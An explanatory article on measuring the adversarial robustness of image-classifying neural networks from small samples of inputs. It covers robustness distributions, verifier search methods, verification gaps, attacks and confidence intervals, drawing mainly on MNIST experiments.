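# Estimating a neural network's robustness from a small sample of inputs

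## What is measured and what is inferred

An image classifier is a program that takes in the brightness of every pixel in an image and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digit 7 or a stop sign. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are trained on labelled images rather than programmed with explicit rules. Even when a network classifies new images very accurately, it is often possible to alter a correctly classified image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network returns another class. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A network is robust to the extent that no such images exist close to the originals.

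How much alteration an image tolerates varies greatly from image to image, even for a single network, and finding the limit for one image can take hours of computing. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* that researchers can measure a few images and draw conclusions about the rest. As evidence, they measured about a hundred images per network and compared the results with a standard probability distribution.

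### The limit for one image

The usual unit for "how slightly" is the largest change to any single pixel, known as the ℓ∞ norm of the change. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A perturbation size of ε = 0.04 then allows every pixel, independently of the others, to become up to 0.04 brighter or darker, which is about 10 of the 255 steps in an ordinary greyscale file. The images within that allowance form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original image $x_0$:

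$$B_\varepsilon(x_0)=\{x:\ \max_i |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le \varepsilon\}$$

The critical ε of a correctly classified image is the largest ε at which the network assigns the same class to every input in the "ball" of radius ε around it. This ball is a cube with one dimension per pixel.

In an invented example, an image has two pixels, with brightness 0.6 and 0.3, and a classifier returns "A" if the first pixel is at least as bright as the second and "B" otherwise. The correct class is A. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the most damaging change darkens the first by ε and brightens the second by ε, which shrinks the difference between them from 0.3 to 0.3 − 2ε. The class stays the same until that difference turns negative, so the critical ε is 0.15.

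A verifier is a program that carries out this kind of reasoning for a real network. At ε = 0.1 it would prove that the difference never falls below 0.1, and at ε = 0.2 it would produce a counterexample such as (0.4, 0.5). An attack only searches for a counterexample and can miss one. Suppose a crude attack darkens the first pixel and leaves the second alone. At ε = 0.2 it reaches (0.4, 0.3), which is still an A, so it fails, although (0.4, 0.5) was also within the allowance. At ε = 0.35 it reaches (0.25, 0.3) and succeeds. The success shows that the critical ε is below 0.35, which is a loose bound. The failure at 0.2 doesn't show whether the critical ε is above or below 0.2. If someone takes the smallest successful perturbation as the critical ε, any error makes the image look more robust than it is.

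In a real network, the scores follow very many linear formulas, each covering a different region of inputs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that verifying robustness exactly is NP-hard. A verifier can therefore also run out of time and return no answer.

### From one score to a curve

Much published work reports robustness at a single ε that the researchers chose beforehand. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that keep their correct class under every perturbation up to that size, or equivalently the share whose critical ε is at least ε. Some researchers count images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation as failures. Bosman and colleagues leave them out, so their robust accuracy is always 100% at ε = 0.

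Write $\varepsilon^*$ for the critical ε of an image picked at random from the population of interest, and $F(\varepsilon)=P(\varepsilon^*\le\varepsilon)$ for its cumulative distribution. Robust accuracy is then

$$R(\varepsilon)=P(\varepsilon^*\ge\varepsilon)=1-P(\varepsilon^*<\varepsilon)=1-F(\varepsilon)$$

where the last step needs only that no noticeable share of images has a critical ε exactly equal to ε. One curve therefore contains the robust accuracy at every ε. The distribution behind it is the robustness distribution of the network.

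Three collections of images recur in this research. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in ten classes, as grey images of 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 colour images, also in ten classes, such as automobiles and trucks. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, consists of photographs of traffic signs. MNIST is by far the easiest for verifiers, and the main evidence for the argument comes from 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks. Two of them, with the names relu_4_1024 and net, show what a single score can hide. The values are for training images:

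| Network | Images correctly classified | Lowest critical ε | Mean critical ε | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.012 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024 | 93 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 93% | 66% |
| net | 99 | 0.013 | 0.042 | 100% | 49% |

The network net is more robust than relu_4_1024 at ε = 0.012, a value that many earlier studies used, but clearly less robust at ε = 0.04. The ranking reverses because relu_4_1024 has a few fragile images and many very robust ones (its median is the highest of the 12), while the values for net lie closer together. The convention on misclassified images doesn't explain the reversal, which would remain if they were counted as failures. In that case, relu_4_1024 would score about 86% and net 99% at ε = 0.012, and about 61% and 49% at ε = 0.04.

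On CIFAR-10, too, the ranking of networks by robustness depends on the threshold ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found this with five differently trained networks in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. The network trained on adversarial examples had the lowest error of the five at ε = 1/255, 38%, but at 8/255 its error was 92%, the highest among the four networks trained for robustness. Risse and colleagues also examined 22 recent conference papers on adversarial robustness, 12 of which gave results for only one threshold.

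One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to summarise the curve by its area. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, average the accuracy under attack over an interval of ε and divide by the accuracy on unaltered images. If the interval covers the whole curve and the critical values are exact, the area has a simple meaning:

$$\int_0^\infty R(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = E[\varepsilon^*]$$

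It is the mean critical ε. By that measure relu_4_1024 wins easily, 0.073 to 0.042, and its weakness at 0.012 disappears from view again.

Nobody knows F itself. What a researcher has is n measured images and their empirical distribution curve,

$$F_n(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{number of measured images with critical }\varepsilon^*\le\varepsilon}{n}$$

This is a staircase that climbs by 1/n at each measured value, or by a little over one percentage point per image when n is 93. To compare the staircase with another curve, Bosman and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which takes the largest vertical distance between the two:

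$$K_n=\sqrt{n}\,\sup_\varepsilon|F_n(\varepsilon)-F(\varepsilon)|$$

Here F is the theoretical curve being tested. For the two networks in the table, the curves are at 0.34 and 0.51 when ε is 0.04, so the largest distance between them is at least 0.17. The gap is multiplied by √n because chance produces smaller gaps in larger samples. A gap of 0.10 becomes 1.0 with 100 images and 2.0 with 400. The KS test then gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the sample came from the theoretical distribution. A two-sample version compares two staircases in the same way, such as one from training images and one from test images.

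### Where the idea comes from

Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016) used this distribution before it had its current name. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, they defined a network's robustness at one image as the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is the same quantity as the critical ε. Their "adversarial frequency" is the probability that this distance is at most ε. They estimated it as the fraction of a random sample that meets this condition, which is $F_n$ evaluated at a single point. A companion statistic, "adversarial severity", is the mean distance among the images that fall below the threshold. Part of their motivation was that existing attacks had been overstating robustness. A network they trained on adversarial examples from one attack looked more robust when measured with that same attack, but their own, more accurate search algorithm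 found no such improvement.

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed looking at all values of ε at once. Their robustness curve plots the share of images for which some perturbation of size up to ε leads to a wrong class, so it starts at the network's ordinary error rate. A second curve, the margin curve, counts every image whose class changes, whether or not the original class was right, and starts at zero. They also showed that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve for a linear classifier, but can change its shape when the decision boundary is curved. The shape of a robustness distribution therefore depends on the network, the population of images and the norm. The ℓ∞ norm only roughly measures how noticeable a change is to people, because visibility depends on where in the image the change falls.

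Risse and colleagues drew such curves for real networks a year later, using attacks. Their curves can therefore overstate the networks' robustness but never understate it. Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn turned to verifiers in a 2023 workshop paper, *A Preliminary Study of Critical Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, which the 2025 journal article extends. A verified value cannot overstate robustness in this way, so it made sense to study the shape of the distribution and what it might imply about other images.

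### The argument and its assumptions

For each of the 12 MNIST networks, Bosman and colleagues took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, dropped the misclassified ones, and estimated the critical ε of the rest. Using the KS test, they found no significant difference between training and test images for any network. For 11 of the 12, they also could not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the critical ε follows a bell curve. They consider this finding important because it allows reasoning about unseen images from the same distribution as the test images. They write that it should therefore be possible to determine a network's robustness "without the need for costly evaluation of a large number of inputs".

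In their closing discussion, they reach much the same conclusion by arguing that a fairly small number of observations is commonly enough to give a reliable distribution. This argument does not depend on the distribution being log-normal, so it is worth keeping separate from the first, since one can fail while the other holds.

A little bookkeeping shows what each version needs. Let $\tilde F_n$ be the staircase of the values actually recorded, $F_n$ the staircase of the true critical values of the same images, and $\hat F$ the smooth curve fitted to the recorded values. The error of the inference at any ε is then

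$$\hat F-F=(\hat F-\tilde F_n)+(\tilde F_n-F_n)+(F_n-F)$$

The terms on the right are the misfit of the chosen shape, measurement error and sampling error. Using the staircase directly, without a fit, leaves only the last two.

The middle term is measurement error. The MNIST search tried only the values 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on, and recorded the largest ε that the verifier proved safe. For an image with a true critical ε of 0.0035, it recorded 0.003. If the verifier's proofs are correct, every recorded value is a lower bound, so $\tilde F_n$ never lies below $F_n$ and the error is on the cautious side, making the network look slightly less robust than it is. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested popular verifiers on cases whose correct answers they knew in advance, and found several numerical tolerance problems and one implementation bug.

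Sampling error, $F_n-F$, is the error that statistics handles best, provided the measured images are a random sample of the population that the claim is about. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) uses learning theory to set the number of images to check for a guarantee about a whole network, without assuming a log-normal curve. The sample must be representative because robustness distributions on MNIST mostly differ significantly between classes, as Bosman, Münz and colleagues found, and a sample with too many images of one fragile digit would give the wrong curve for the rest. The result also applies only to the particular trained network that was measured. Training the same architecture again from another random seed produces a different network, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how far certified robustness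 can vary between such networks.

The remaining term, $\hat F-\tilde F_n$, arises only when a curve is fitted, and it is the only term that a KS test of the log-normal shape checks. A good fit can be more accurate than the staircase, because a smooth curve of the right shape reduces the random variation from a small sample. A curve of the wrong shape adds its own error, which may occur where the sample has too few images to reveal it, such as in the lower tail, where the least robust images are.

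F gives the share of images in a population that withstand a given ε, so it can't be used to find the robustness of the worst image or of any particular one. For the network called net, all 99 training images withstood ε = 0.012, and the lowest recorded value was 0.013. The lowest value among its 99 test images was 0.005, less than half of that, although the mean was only slightly lower (0.038, compared with 0.042) and the KS test found no significant difference between the two sets. If 49% of the population withstand ε = 0.04, a randomly drawn image has a 49% chance of withstanding it, but someone still has to run the verifier on that image to find out whether it does.

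## Obtaining a robustness value for one image

A verifier checks one image at one perturbation size, ε, at a time. To find the image's critical ε, researchers run the verifier at several values of ε and narrow down the point where the answer changes. The precision of the result depends mainly on how many of these runs produce an answer.

### A single query

Most networks in this research consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if positive, or zero otherwise. Within a small ball around an image, most of these sums keep the same sign whatever the perturbation, so those neurons follow linear formulas. The difficulty comes from the neurons whose sum can take either sign.

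α,β-CROWN, one of the two verifiers that Bosman and colleagues used, works through the network layer by layer and computes lower and upper limits for each neuron. If the limits at the last layer guarantee that the correct class has the highest score, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the program picks a neuron that could go either way, treats "positive" and "negative" as two separate cases and computes tighter limits for each. It repeats this until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why a query can take seconds or run for hours.

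A larger ε lets more neurons change sign, so proofs take more computation as ε grows. But far above the critical ε, counterexamples are plentiful and easy to find. The hardest queries therefore tend to lie close to the critical ε, and the search has to make some of them to locate it.

### Binary search and k-binary search

For the 12 MNIST networks, Bosman and colleagues allowed 200 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. They don't all need to be tested, because one result can settle many values. A proof of robustness at 0.087 also covers every smaller ε, since the smaller balls lie inside the larger one, and a counterexample at 0.101 also lies in every larger ball.

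Suppose an image has a critical ε of 0.0905. Ordinary binary search starts in the middle of the grid, at 0.199, and finds a counterexample, which removes the upper half. At 0.099 it finds another. It then obtains proofs at 0.049, 0.073 and 0.085, a counterexample at 0.091, and proofs at 0.087 and 0.089. Since 0.089 and 0.091 are neighbours on the grid, the search ends and records 0.089. Eight answers are always enough for this grid, because eight halvings can distinguish 256 outcomes and there are only 201.

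The weakness of this method is that each query has to wait for the one before it, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take. k-binary search, which Bosman and colleagues adapted from earlier work on searching with delayed answers, runs k queries at the same time. The k values cut the remaining range into k + 1 equal parts, and as soon as one answer makes another query redundant, the program cancels the redundant one. For the same image and k = 2, a search could go like this:

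| Round | Values of ε tried together | First answer | Cancelled | Critical ε now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 and 0.267 | counterexample at 0.133 | 0.267 | 0 and 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.043 and 0.087 | proof at 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.087 and 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.101 and 0.117 | counterexample at 0.101 | 0.117 | 0.087 and 0.101 |
| 4 | 0.091 and 0.095 | counterexample at 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.087 and 0.091 |
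| 5 | 0.089 | proof at 0.089 | none | 0.089 and 0.091 |

The search starts nine queries instead of eight but waits only five times. The answers don't always arrive in such a convenient order. If the counterexample at 0.267 had come first, it would not have settled the query at 0.133, which would have kept running while the free processor started on another value in the remaining range.

Bosman and colleagues compared five values of k on the training images of all 12 networks, with a limit of one hour per query. The figures are averages per network-image pair, except for the maximum and the share of cancelled queries:

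| k | Queries | Most queries for one pair | Queries cancelled | Computing time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.68 | 74 | 1% | 10,162 s | 9,781 s |
| 2 | 11.78 | 19 | 15% | 12,750 s | 6,717 s |
| 4 | 18.33 | 31 | 31% | 19,582 s | 5,574 s |
| 8 | 28.51 | 54 | 49% | 27,234 s | 4,433 s |
| 16 | 22.46 | 54 | 48% | 15,657 s | 5,878 s |

All five settings gave the same recorded values, so the choice of k affects only the elapsed time and the computing time. Going from one query at a time to two cut the elapsed time by 31% and raised the computing time by 25%. With k = 8 the elapsed time fell further, but the computing time was 2.7 times that of ordinary binary search. The elapsed time stopped falling at k = 16, probably because the queries had to share a fixed amount of memory.

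The average number of queries was lowest at k = 2, at 11.78, although ordinary binary search (k = 1) should have needed fewer. In theory, k = 1 needs at most 8 queries on this grid, while k = 2 needs up to 11. The average for k = 1 was higher because many of its queries failed. The verifier ran out of memory on 5,643 of 14,547 queries with k = 1, against 131 of 13,516 with k = 2, even though a query running alone should have had the most memory. The comparison does show that parallel queries save waiting time, but it is weaker evidence that running two at once inherently takes the fewest queries.

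Some verifiers skip the search and solve for the smallest harmful perturbation directly. Bosman and colleagues preferred a search because it works with any verifier, including future ones. Their open-source Python package, VERONA, keeps the files, the search procedure and the verifier separate, so a user can replace the verifier, the images or the property under test without rewriting the rest.

### What a hundred images cost

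At k = 2, the 2,301 network-image pairs took 8,132 hours of processor time, or about three and a half hours per pair. The time per image varied a lot between networks: net_256x2 took about 26 minutes, and net_256x4, which has two more layers, took more than five hours.

At the average rate, a hundred images take about 350 processor hours. The full MNIST test set of 10,000 images would take roughly 35,000 hours for a single network, or four years on one processor core. The case for measuring only a sample is therefore strong even for these small networks on the easiest of the three image collections.

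### When the verifier gives no answer

Suppose that in the search above the verifier had proved 0.087 safe, run out of time at 0.089, 0.091 and 0.093, and found a counterexample at 0.095. The program would record 0.087. The true critical ε is at least 0.087 and less than 0.095, and the results don't narrow it further.

Bosman and colleagues use three measures for such failures. The verification gap of an image is the distance between the largest ε with a proof and the smallest ε with a counterexample, here 0.008. It cannot be smaller than one grid step. A critical termination occurs when at least one query between those two ε values fails because of time, memory or some other error. In the example, a time-out at 0.05 would not have mattered, because the proof at 0.087 also covers 0.05. An unsolved instance is an image for which every query failed, so it has no recorded value.

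Such failures were rare for the 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, where 61 of the 2,301 pairs (2.7%) ended in critical terminations. They became common when the researchers tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image, and used GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, mostly made the failures more common. In the table below, "PGD" marks networks trained on images from projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to all pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. All figures are for test images. The smallest possible gap is 0.002 for MNIST and 0.0039 for the other two datasets.

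| Network | Training | Critical terminations | Unsolved | Mean recorded ε | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nn | standard | 5% | 0% | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, nn | PGD | 35% | 0% | 0.268 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | standard | 19% | 0% | 0.073 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, relu_4_1024 | PGD | 31% | 0% | 0.290 | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convMedG (convolutional) | standard | 78% | 0% | 0.127 | 0.016 |
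| MNIST, convMedG (convolutional) | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.288 | 0.036 |
| GTSRB, 7_1024 | standard | 63% | 0% | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| GTSRB, 7_1024 | PGD | 85% | 0% | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, 7_1024 | standard | 44% | 30% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, 7_1024 | PGD | 30% | 62% | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, conv_big (convolutional) | standard | 39% | 22% | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, conv_big (convolutional) | PGD | 51% | 47% | 0.010 | 0.046 |

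How much a gap matters depends on its size relative to the recorded value. For the adversarially trained relu_4_1024, the gap is about 1% of the mean recorded value, so it hardly matters. For the GTSRB network with the same training, it is nearly twice the mean, so the measurement barely constrains the critical ε. For CIFAR-10's 7_1024, critical terminations fell from 44% to 30%, but the share of images with no answer doubled, so the fall isn't an improvement.

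The adversarially trained GTSRB network took 1,180 hours of GPU time over its training and test images, almost all of it spent on 1,169 queries that hit the one-hour limit and returned nothing. On CIFAR-10, the main obstacle was errors other than time-outs. The PGD-trained 7_1024 network had 7,829 such errors and 219 time-outs, so a longer time limit would probably have helped very little.

One likely reason adversarial training increases measurement time is that it raises the critical ε, so the decisive queries concern larger balls, in which more neurons can change sign. Training for robustness doesn't always make measurement slower. A small convolutional MNIST network trained with DiffAI, which builds a verifier-like approximation into training, took 160 hours to measure, compared with 537 for its conventionally trained counterpart. Its average gap was 0.006, half that of the counterpart.

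### How the gaps bend the distribution

Every measured image has a recorded value at or below its true critical ε and a counterexample above it. Two staircases therefore enclose the true one. Let $\tilde F_n$ be the staircase of the recorded values, as before, and $G_n$ the staircase of the smallest counterexamples. Then at every ε

$$G_n(\varepsilon)\le F_n(\varepsilon)\le \tilde F_n(\varepsilon)$$

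If the two outer curves nearly coincide, the measurement error is negligible. Bosman and colleagues compared the curves using a KS test and found no significant difference for the fully connected MNIST networks, with or without adversarial training. The curves differed significantly for most of the convolutional networks and the GTSRB networks.

The gap between the recorded and critical values differs between images, so it changes the shape of the recorded curve as well as shifting it to the left. For example, if four images have critical values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and the verifier never completes a proof above 0.03 within its time limit, the recorded values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03. Half of these images withstand ε = 0.04, but the recorded share is zero. The distribution's long right tail becomes a single step at 0.03, so a test of its shape is partly a test of the verifier's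 limits.

The same thing can happen at the bottom. For CIFAR-10 and for the convolutional GTSRB networks, many recorded values were exactly 0, which means only that the verifier did not prove robustness at any positive ε. Such an image may be fragile, or it may be robust but hard to verify.

Unsolved images cause a different problem because they drop out of the sample. For the adversarially trained 7_1024 network, only 18 of the 47 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images had a recorded value. If robust images are harder or easier to verify than fragile ones, those 18 no longer represent the 47. Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from further analysis. They chose not to replace the missing images with ones the verifier could solve, because that would have biased the sample towards easily verified images.

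Gaps can also make a comparison between two networks inconclusive. For the GTSRB network in the table, the recorded means and average gaps imply that the true mean critical ε is between 0.007 and 0.017 with standard training and between 0.015 and 0.044 with PGD training. The PGD-trained network is very probably more robust on average, but the intervals overlap slightly.

### Measuring with attacks

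An attack takes much less computation, and it runs on networks that no complete verifier can handle. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed one to find the smallest harmful perturbation. At each step, their attack approximates the network as linear near the current image and calculates the closest point at which the class would change. It moves there, with a bias towards the original image. Once the class has changed, it goes a tenth of the way back to the original and repeats the process to find a closer counterexample. The size of the smallest perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the critical ε. Because the attack yields a size for each image, a single run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε, whereas PGD needs a new run for each threshold.

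How close the upper bound comes to the truth depends on the attack, and the attack's result doesn't show how large the gap is. Croce and Hein found that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimated the smallest perturbation. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a very large number, for example, changes neither an image's class nor its critical ε, because the highest score remains the highest. But the usual form of PGD follows the slope of an error function calculated from the scores, and for correctly classified images that slope becomes practically zero. The attack then has no direction to follow and fails on many images, which makes the network appear extremely robust. Croce and Hein's attack gives the same result before and after the multiplication.

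Ordinary differences between attacks are smaller but still matter. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with two attacks at the same perturbation size. PGD left the network with 61% of its accuracy on unaltered images, while AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, left it with 52%. The PGD figure is therefore at least nine points too high, and the AutoAttack figure may also be too high.

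Measuring more images doesn't remove this error. Suppose the critical values in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and an attack returns 1.3 times the true value for every image. The true robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 is 60%. The attack finds a counterexample of size 0.04 or less only if the critical ε is at most 0.04/1.3, or about 0.031, so the measured figure is 69%. With 100 images, chance typically moves the result by up to nine points in either direction, which is barely enough to reach 60%. With 10,000 images, it moves the result by less than one point, so the estimate stays near 69%. If every value is too large by a factor c, the staircase approaches $F(\varepsilon/c)$ instead of $F(\varepsilon)$ as the sample grows. Verification gaps also cause an error that persists in larger samples, but in the opposite direction.

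Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that the true robust accuracy lies between the share of images with a proof and the share that survives an attack, so using both measurements shows how large the uncertainty is. They work with incomplete verifiers, which replace the network with a simpler approximation. A proof from such a verifier is valid, but an image without a proof may still be robust. In one MNIST example, a fast verifier certified 14% of the images and a slower one 22%. Running the fast one first and the slower one only on the remaining images certified 36%, and took 72 minutes instead of the 156 the slower one needed alone. This narrowed the range for the network's robust accuracy from 22–48% to 36–48%.

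### Estimates from random perturbations

Other methods estimate how often a random perturbation changes the class, rather than determining whether any perturbation can. This is reasonable if the perturbation comes from a scratched lens or a noisy transmission, not from an attacker. It is also much easier to do for large networks.

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) needs only a few hundred to a thousand randomly perturbed copies of an image. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives to any wrong class. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates the probability that the score exceeds a threshold, such as 60%. In the paper's worked example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated probability of avoiding a confident mistake was 96%.

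The method uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability of rare events from a small sample, so the estimate depends on how well the curve fits. On CIFAR-10, the scores passed a test for normality for fewer than 13% of the images. Levy and Katz therefore transform the scores first, by raising them to a power or taking logarithms, and test again. The method then produced a result for about 90% of the images at ε = 0.04, and it processed all 10,000 test images in 37 minutes. Levy and Katz regard the test for normality as a guarantee that the results are sound, which seems too strong, because a thousand scores can look normal and still provide little evidence about events that happen once in a million perturbations.

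Even a perfect estimate of this probability would leave the critical ε open. Consider an invented classifier for images of 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST image, that keeps the correct class as long as the sum of all pixel changes does not exceed 7.84. The worst perturbation brightens every pixel by the same amount, and 784 × 0.01 = 7.84, so the critical ε is 0.01. Now allow ten times as much and let each pixel change at random by anything between −0.1 and 0.1. Most of the changes cancel out. The sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

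$$0.1\times\sqrt{784/3}\approx 1.62$$

To change the class, it would have to exceed its mean by 4.85 standard deviations, which happens in about 6 of 10 million cases. A researcher who tried a thousand random perturbations at ε = 0.1 would almost certainly see no mistakes, even though a perturbation a tenth of that size can change the class.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates such small probabilities without assuming a normal curve. Its method, multilevel splitting, starts by drawing, for example, 10,000 random perturbations and keeping the 10% that come closest to changing the class. It then generates 10,000 new perturbations from these by small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level already reached, and again keeps the closest 10%. If perturbations that change the class first make up a tenth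 of the sample in the sixth round, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

Multilevel splitting was tested on a small collision-prediction network, using 500 properties whose correct answers were known. Of these, 172 had counterexamples. Plain random sampling missed the counterexamples for eight of the 172, even with ten billion samples, and took about three minutes per property. Multilevel splitting found counterexamples for all 172 and took about three seconds per property. Any counterexample it finds in the ball around an image also gives a valid upper bound on the critical ε.

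The method can report zero even when harmful perturbations exist, because it has to stop at some minimum probability, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one of the experiments. For the invented classifier above, ε = 0.011 is 10% larger than the critical value, but the share of harmful perturbations is below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰, so the method would stop and report zero. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss the nearest counterexample and may not suit situations with a capable adversary.

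All these estimates also depend on which random perturbations one considers. Noise that changes each pixel independently tends to cancel out, as in the calculation, but a shadow or a change in lighting affects many pixels together. Wang and colleagues address this by looking for the distribution of perturbations that does the most damage. Their score is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all admissible distributions,

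$$S(x,y)=\inf_{\omega}\,P_{\delta\sim\omega}\big(h(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where h is the classifier, y the correct class and ω the distribution from which the perturbation δ comes. In practice they train a small additional model to produce a harmful mixture of normal distributions for each image. The results for one conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, show how far apart the measures can be. The score was 97% for uniform noise, 76% for the learned distribution and 0% under AutoAttack. The restriction to certain distributions is essential here. If all the probability could sit on a single adversarial example, the score would be the same as in the worst case.

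The share of harmful perturbations and the critical ε can rank two networks in opposite orders. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers. The first has a more distant nearest counterexample, but it also misclassifies more of the ball around the image. Across real networks, though, the paper reports a strong correlation between the sizes of the counterexamples that attacks find and the largest ε at which the harmful share stays below a small threshold. A random-perturbation score may therefore be a useful rough guide for comparing networks. It can't replace a critical ε in a robustness distribution, because it measures how common harmful perturbations are rather than how small they can be.

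### What verifiers can handle now

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the clearest picture of current verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools and 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN came first, as it has every year since 2021, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The problem sets included networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, image datasets with 100 and 200 classes, and a version of VGG-16, an image classifier with well over a hundred million parameters. The networks that Bosman and colleagues measured have at most about eight million parameters.

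The rules discourage careless claims by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample that the organisers can check.

Good results in the competition don't translate directly into robustness distributions, though. Each problem fixes ε in advance, so solving it corresponds to one query in a search that needs about ten. The people who propose the problems choose ε, while a search for the critical ε always ends up at the hardest values. But the competition also allows far less time. The time limits in a problem set can total at most six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes per problem for a set of a hundred, compared with the hour per query in the MNIST experiments.

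The tools are still getting faster. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a recent addition to α,β-CROWN that discards parts of the ball known to contain no counterexample. According to Kaulen and colleagues, this addition cut the running time by more than half on one kind of problem from control engineering.

Verifying several images together can also save time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents a verifier that groups images of the same class for which a network's neurons behave similarly. It analyses each image separately through the first layers, then merges the group at an intermediate layer and tries to prove the whole group robust at once. If that fails, it removes the image that seems to be responsible and continues with the others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this was on average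 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one, and in the best case it cut the verification time from 24 hours to 6.

This method uses the same ε for all images, so each run gives the sample's robust accuracy at that perturbation size. Someone who needs only a few points on the curve could use it and skip the search for each image's critical value.

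## What a random sample shows without assuming a distribution

Suppose that every critical ε is exact and that the measured images are drawn independently at random from the population. Dropping the misclassified images leaves a random sample of the images the network classifies correctly. The only error is then the sampling error, $F_n-F$, and we can work out its likely size without knowing anything about the shape of F.

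### Robust accuracy at one perturbation size

At a fixed ε, each image either withstands the perturbation or fails. If a share p of the population withstands it, the number X of robust images in a sample of n follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Say that 93 images out of 100 are robust. The obvious estimate of p is 93%, but a population with p = 90% or p = 95% could easily produce the same count. The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every p that the count does not make implausible. Its lower limit is the p at which 93 or more robust images would turn up in only 2.5% of samples, and its upper limit is the p at which 93 or fewer would:

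$$P(X\ge 93\mid p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 93\mid p_U)=0.025$$

A computer solves both equations numerically, as NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its statistics handbook. The resulting interval is 86.1% to 97.1%. The 95% confidence describes the procedure, which produces an interval containing the true robust accuracy for at least 95% of random samples.

A textbook formula, $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 88% to 98% for the same count. It replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve, a poor approximation for small samples and for shares close to 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper about testing language models, points out that this interval shrinks towards zero width as the observed share nears 0 or 1. If 99 images out of 99 were robust, the formula would put the robust accuracy at exactly 100%, with no uncertainty.

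Wilson's interval is a better approximation. It gives 86.3% to 96.6% for 93 out of 100, and it was among the two best methods for pass/fail data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compared intervals on small AI evaluations. Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the exact interval reaches its stated confidence for every possible p but is wider, while approximate intervals reach it on average but fall short for some values of p. In this example the exact interval is less than one percentage point wider than Wilson's, which seems acceptable if someone's safety depends on the network.

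### When no image fails

For the network called net, all 99 correctly classified training images withstood ε = 0.012. If a share q of the population fails at that ε, the chance that a random sample of n contains no failure is $(1-q)^n$. A large q makes a clean sample very unlikely. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for q gives the largest failure share that is still plausible:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

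The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For n = 99 the bound is 3.0%, so a sample with no failures is compatible with a population in which 3% of images fail. At least one of the net's 99 test images did fail at 0.012.

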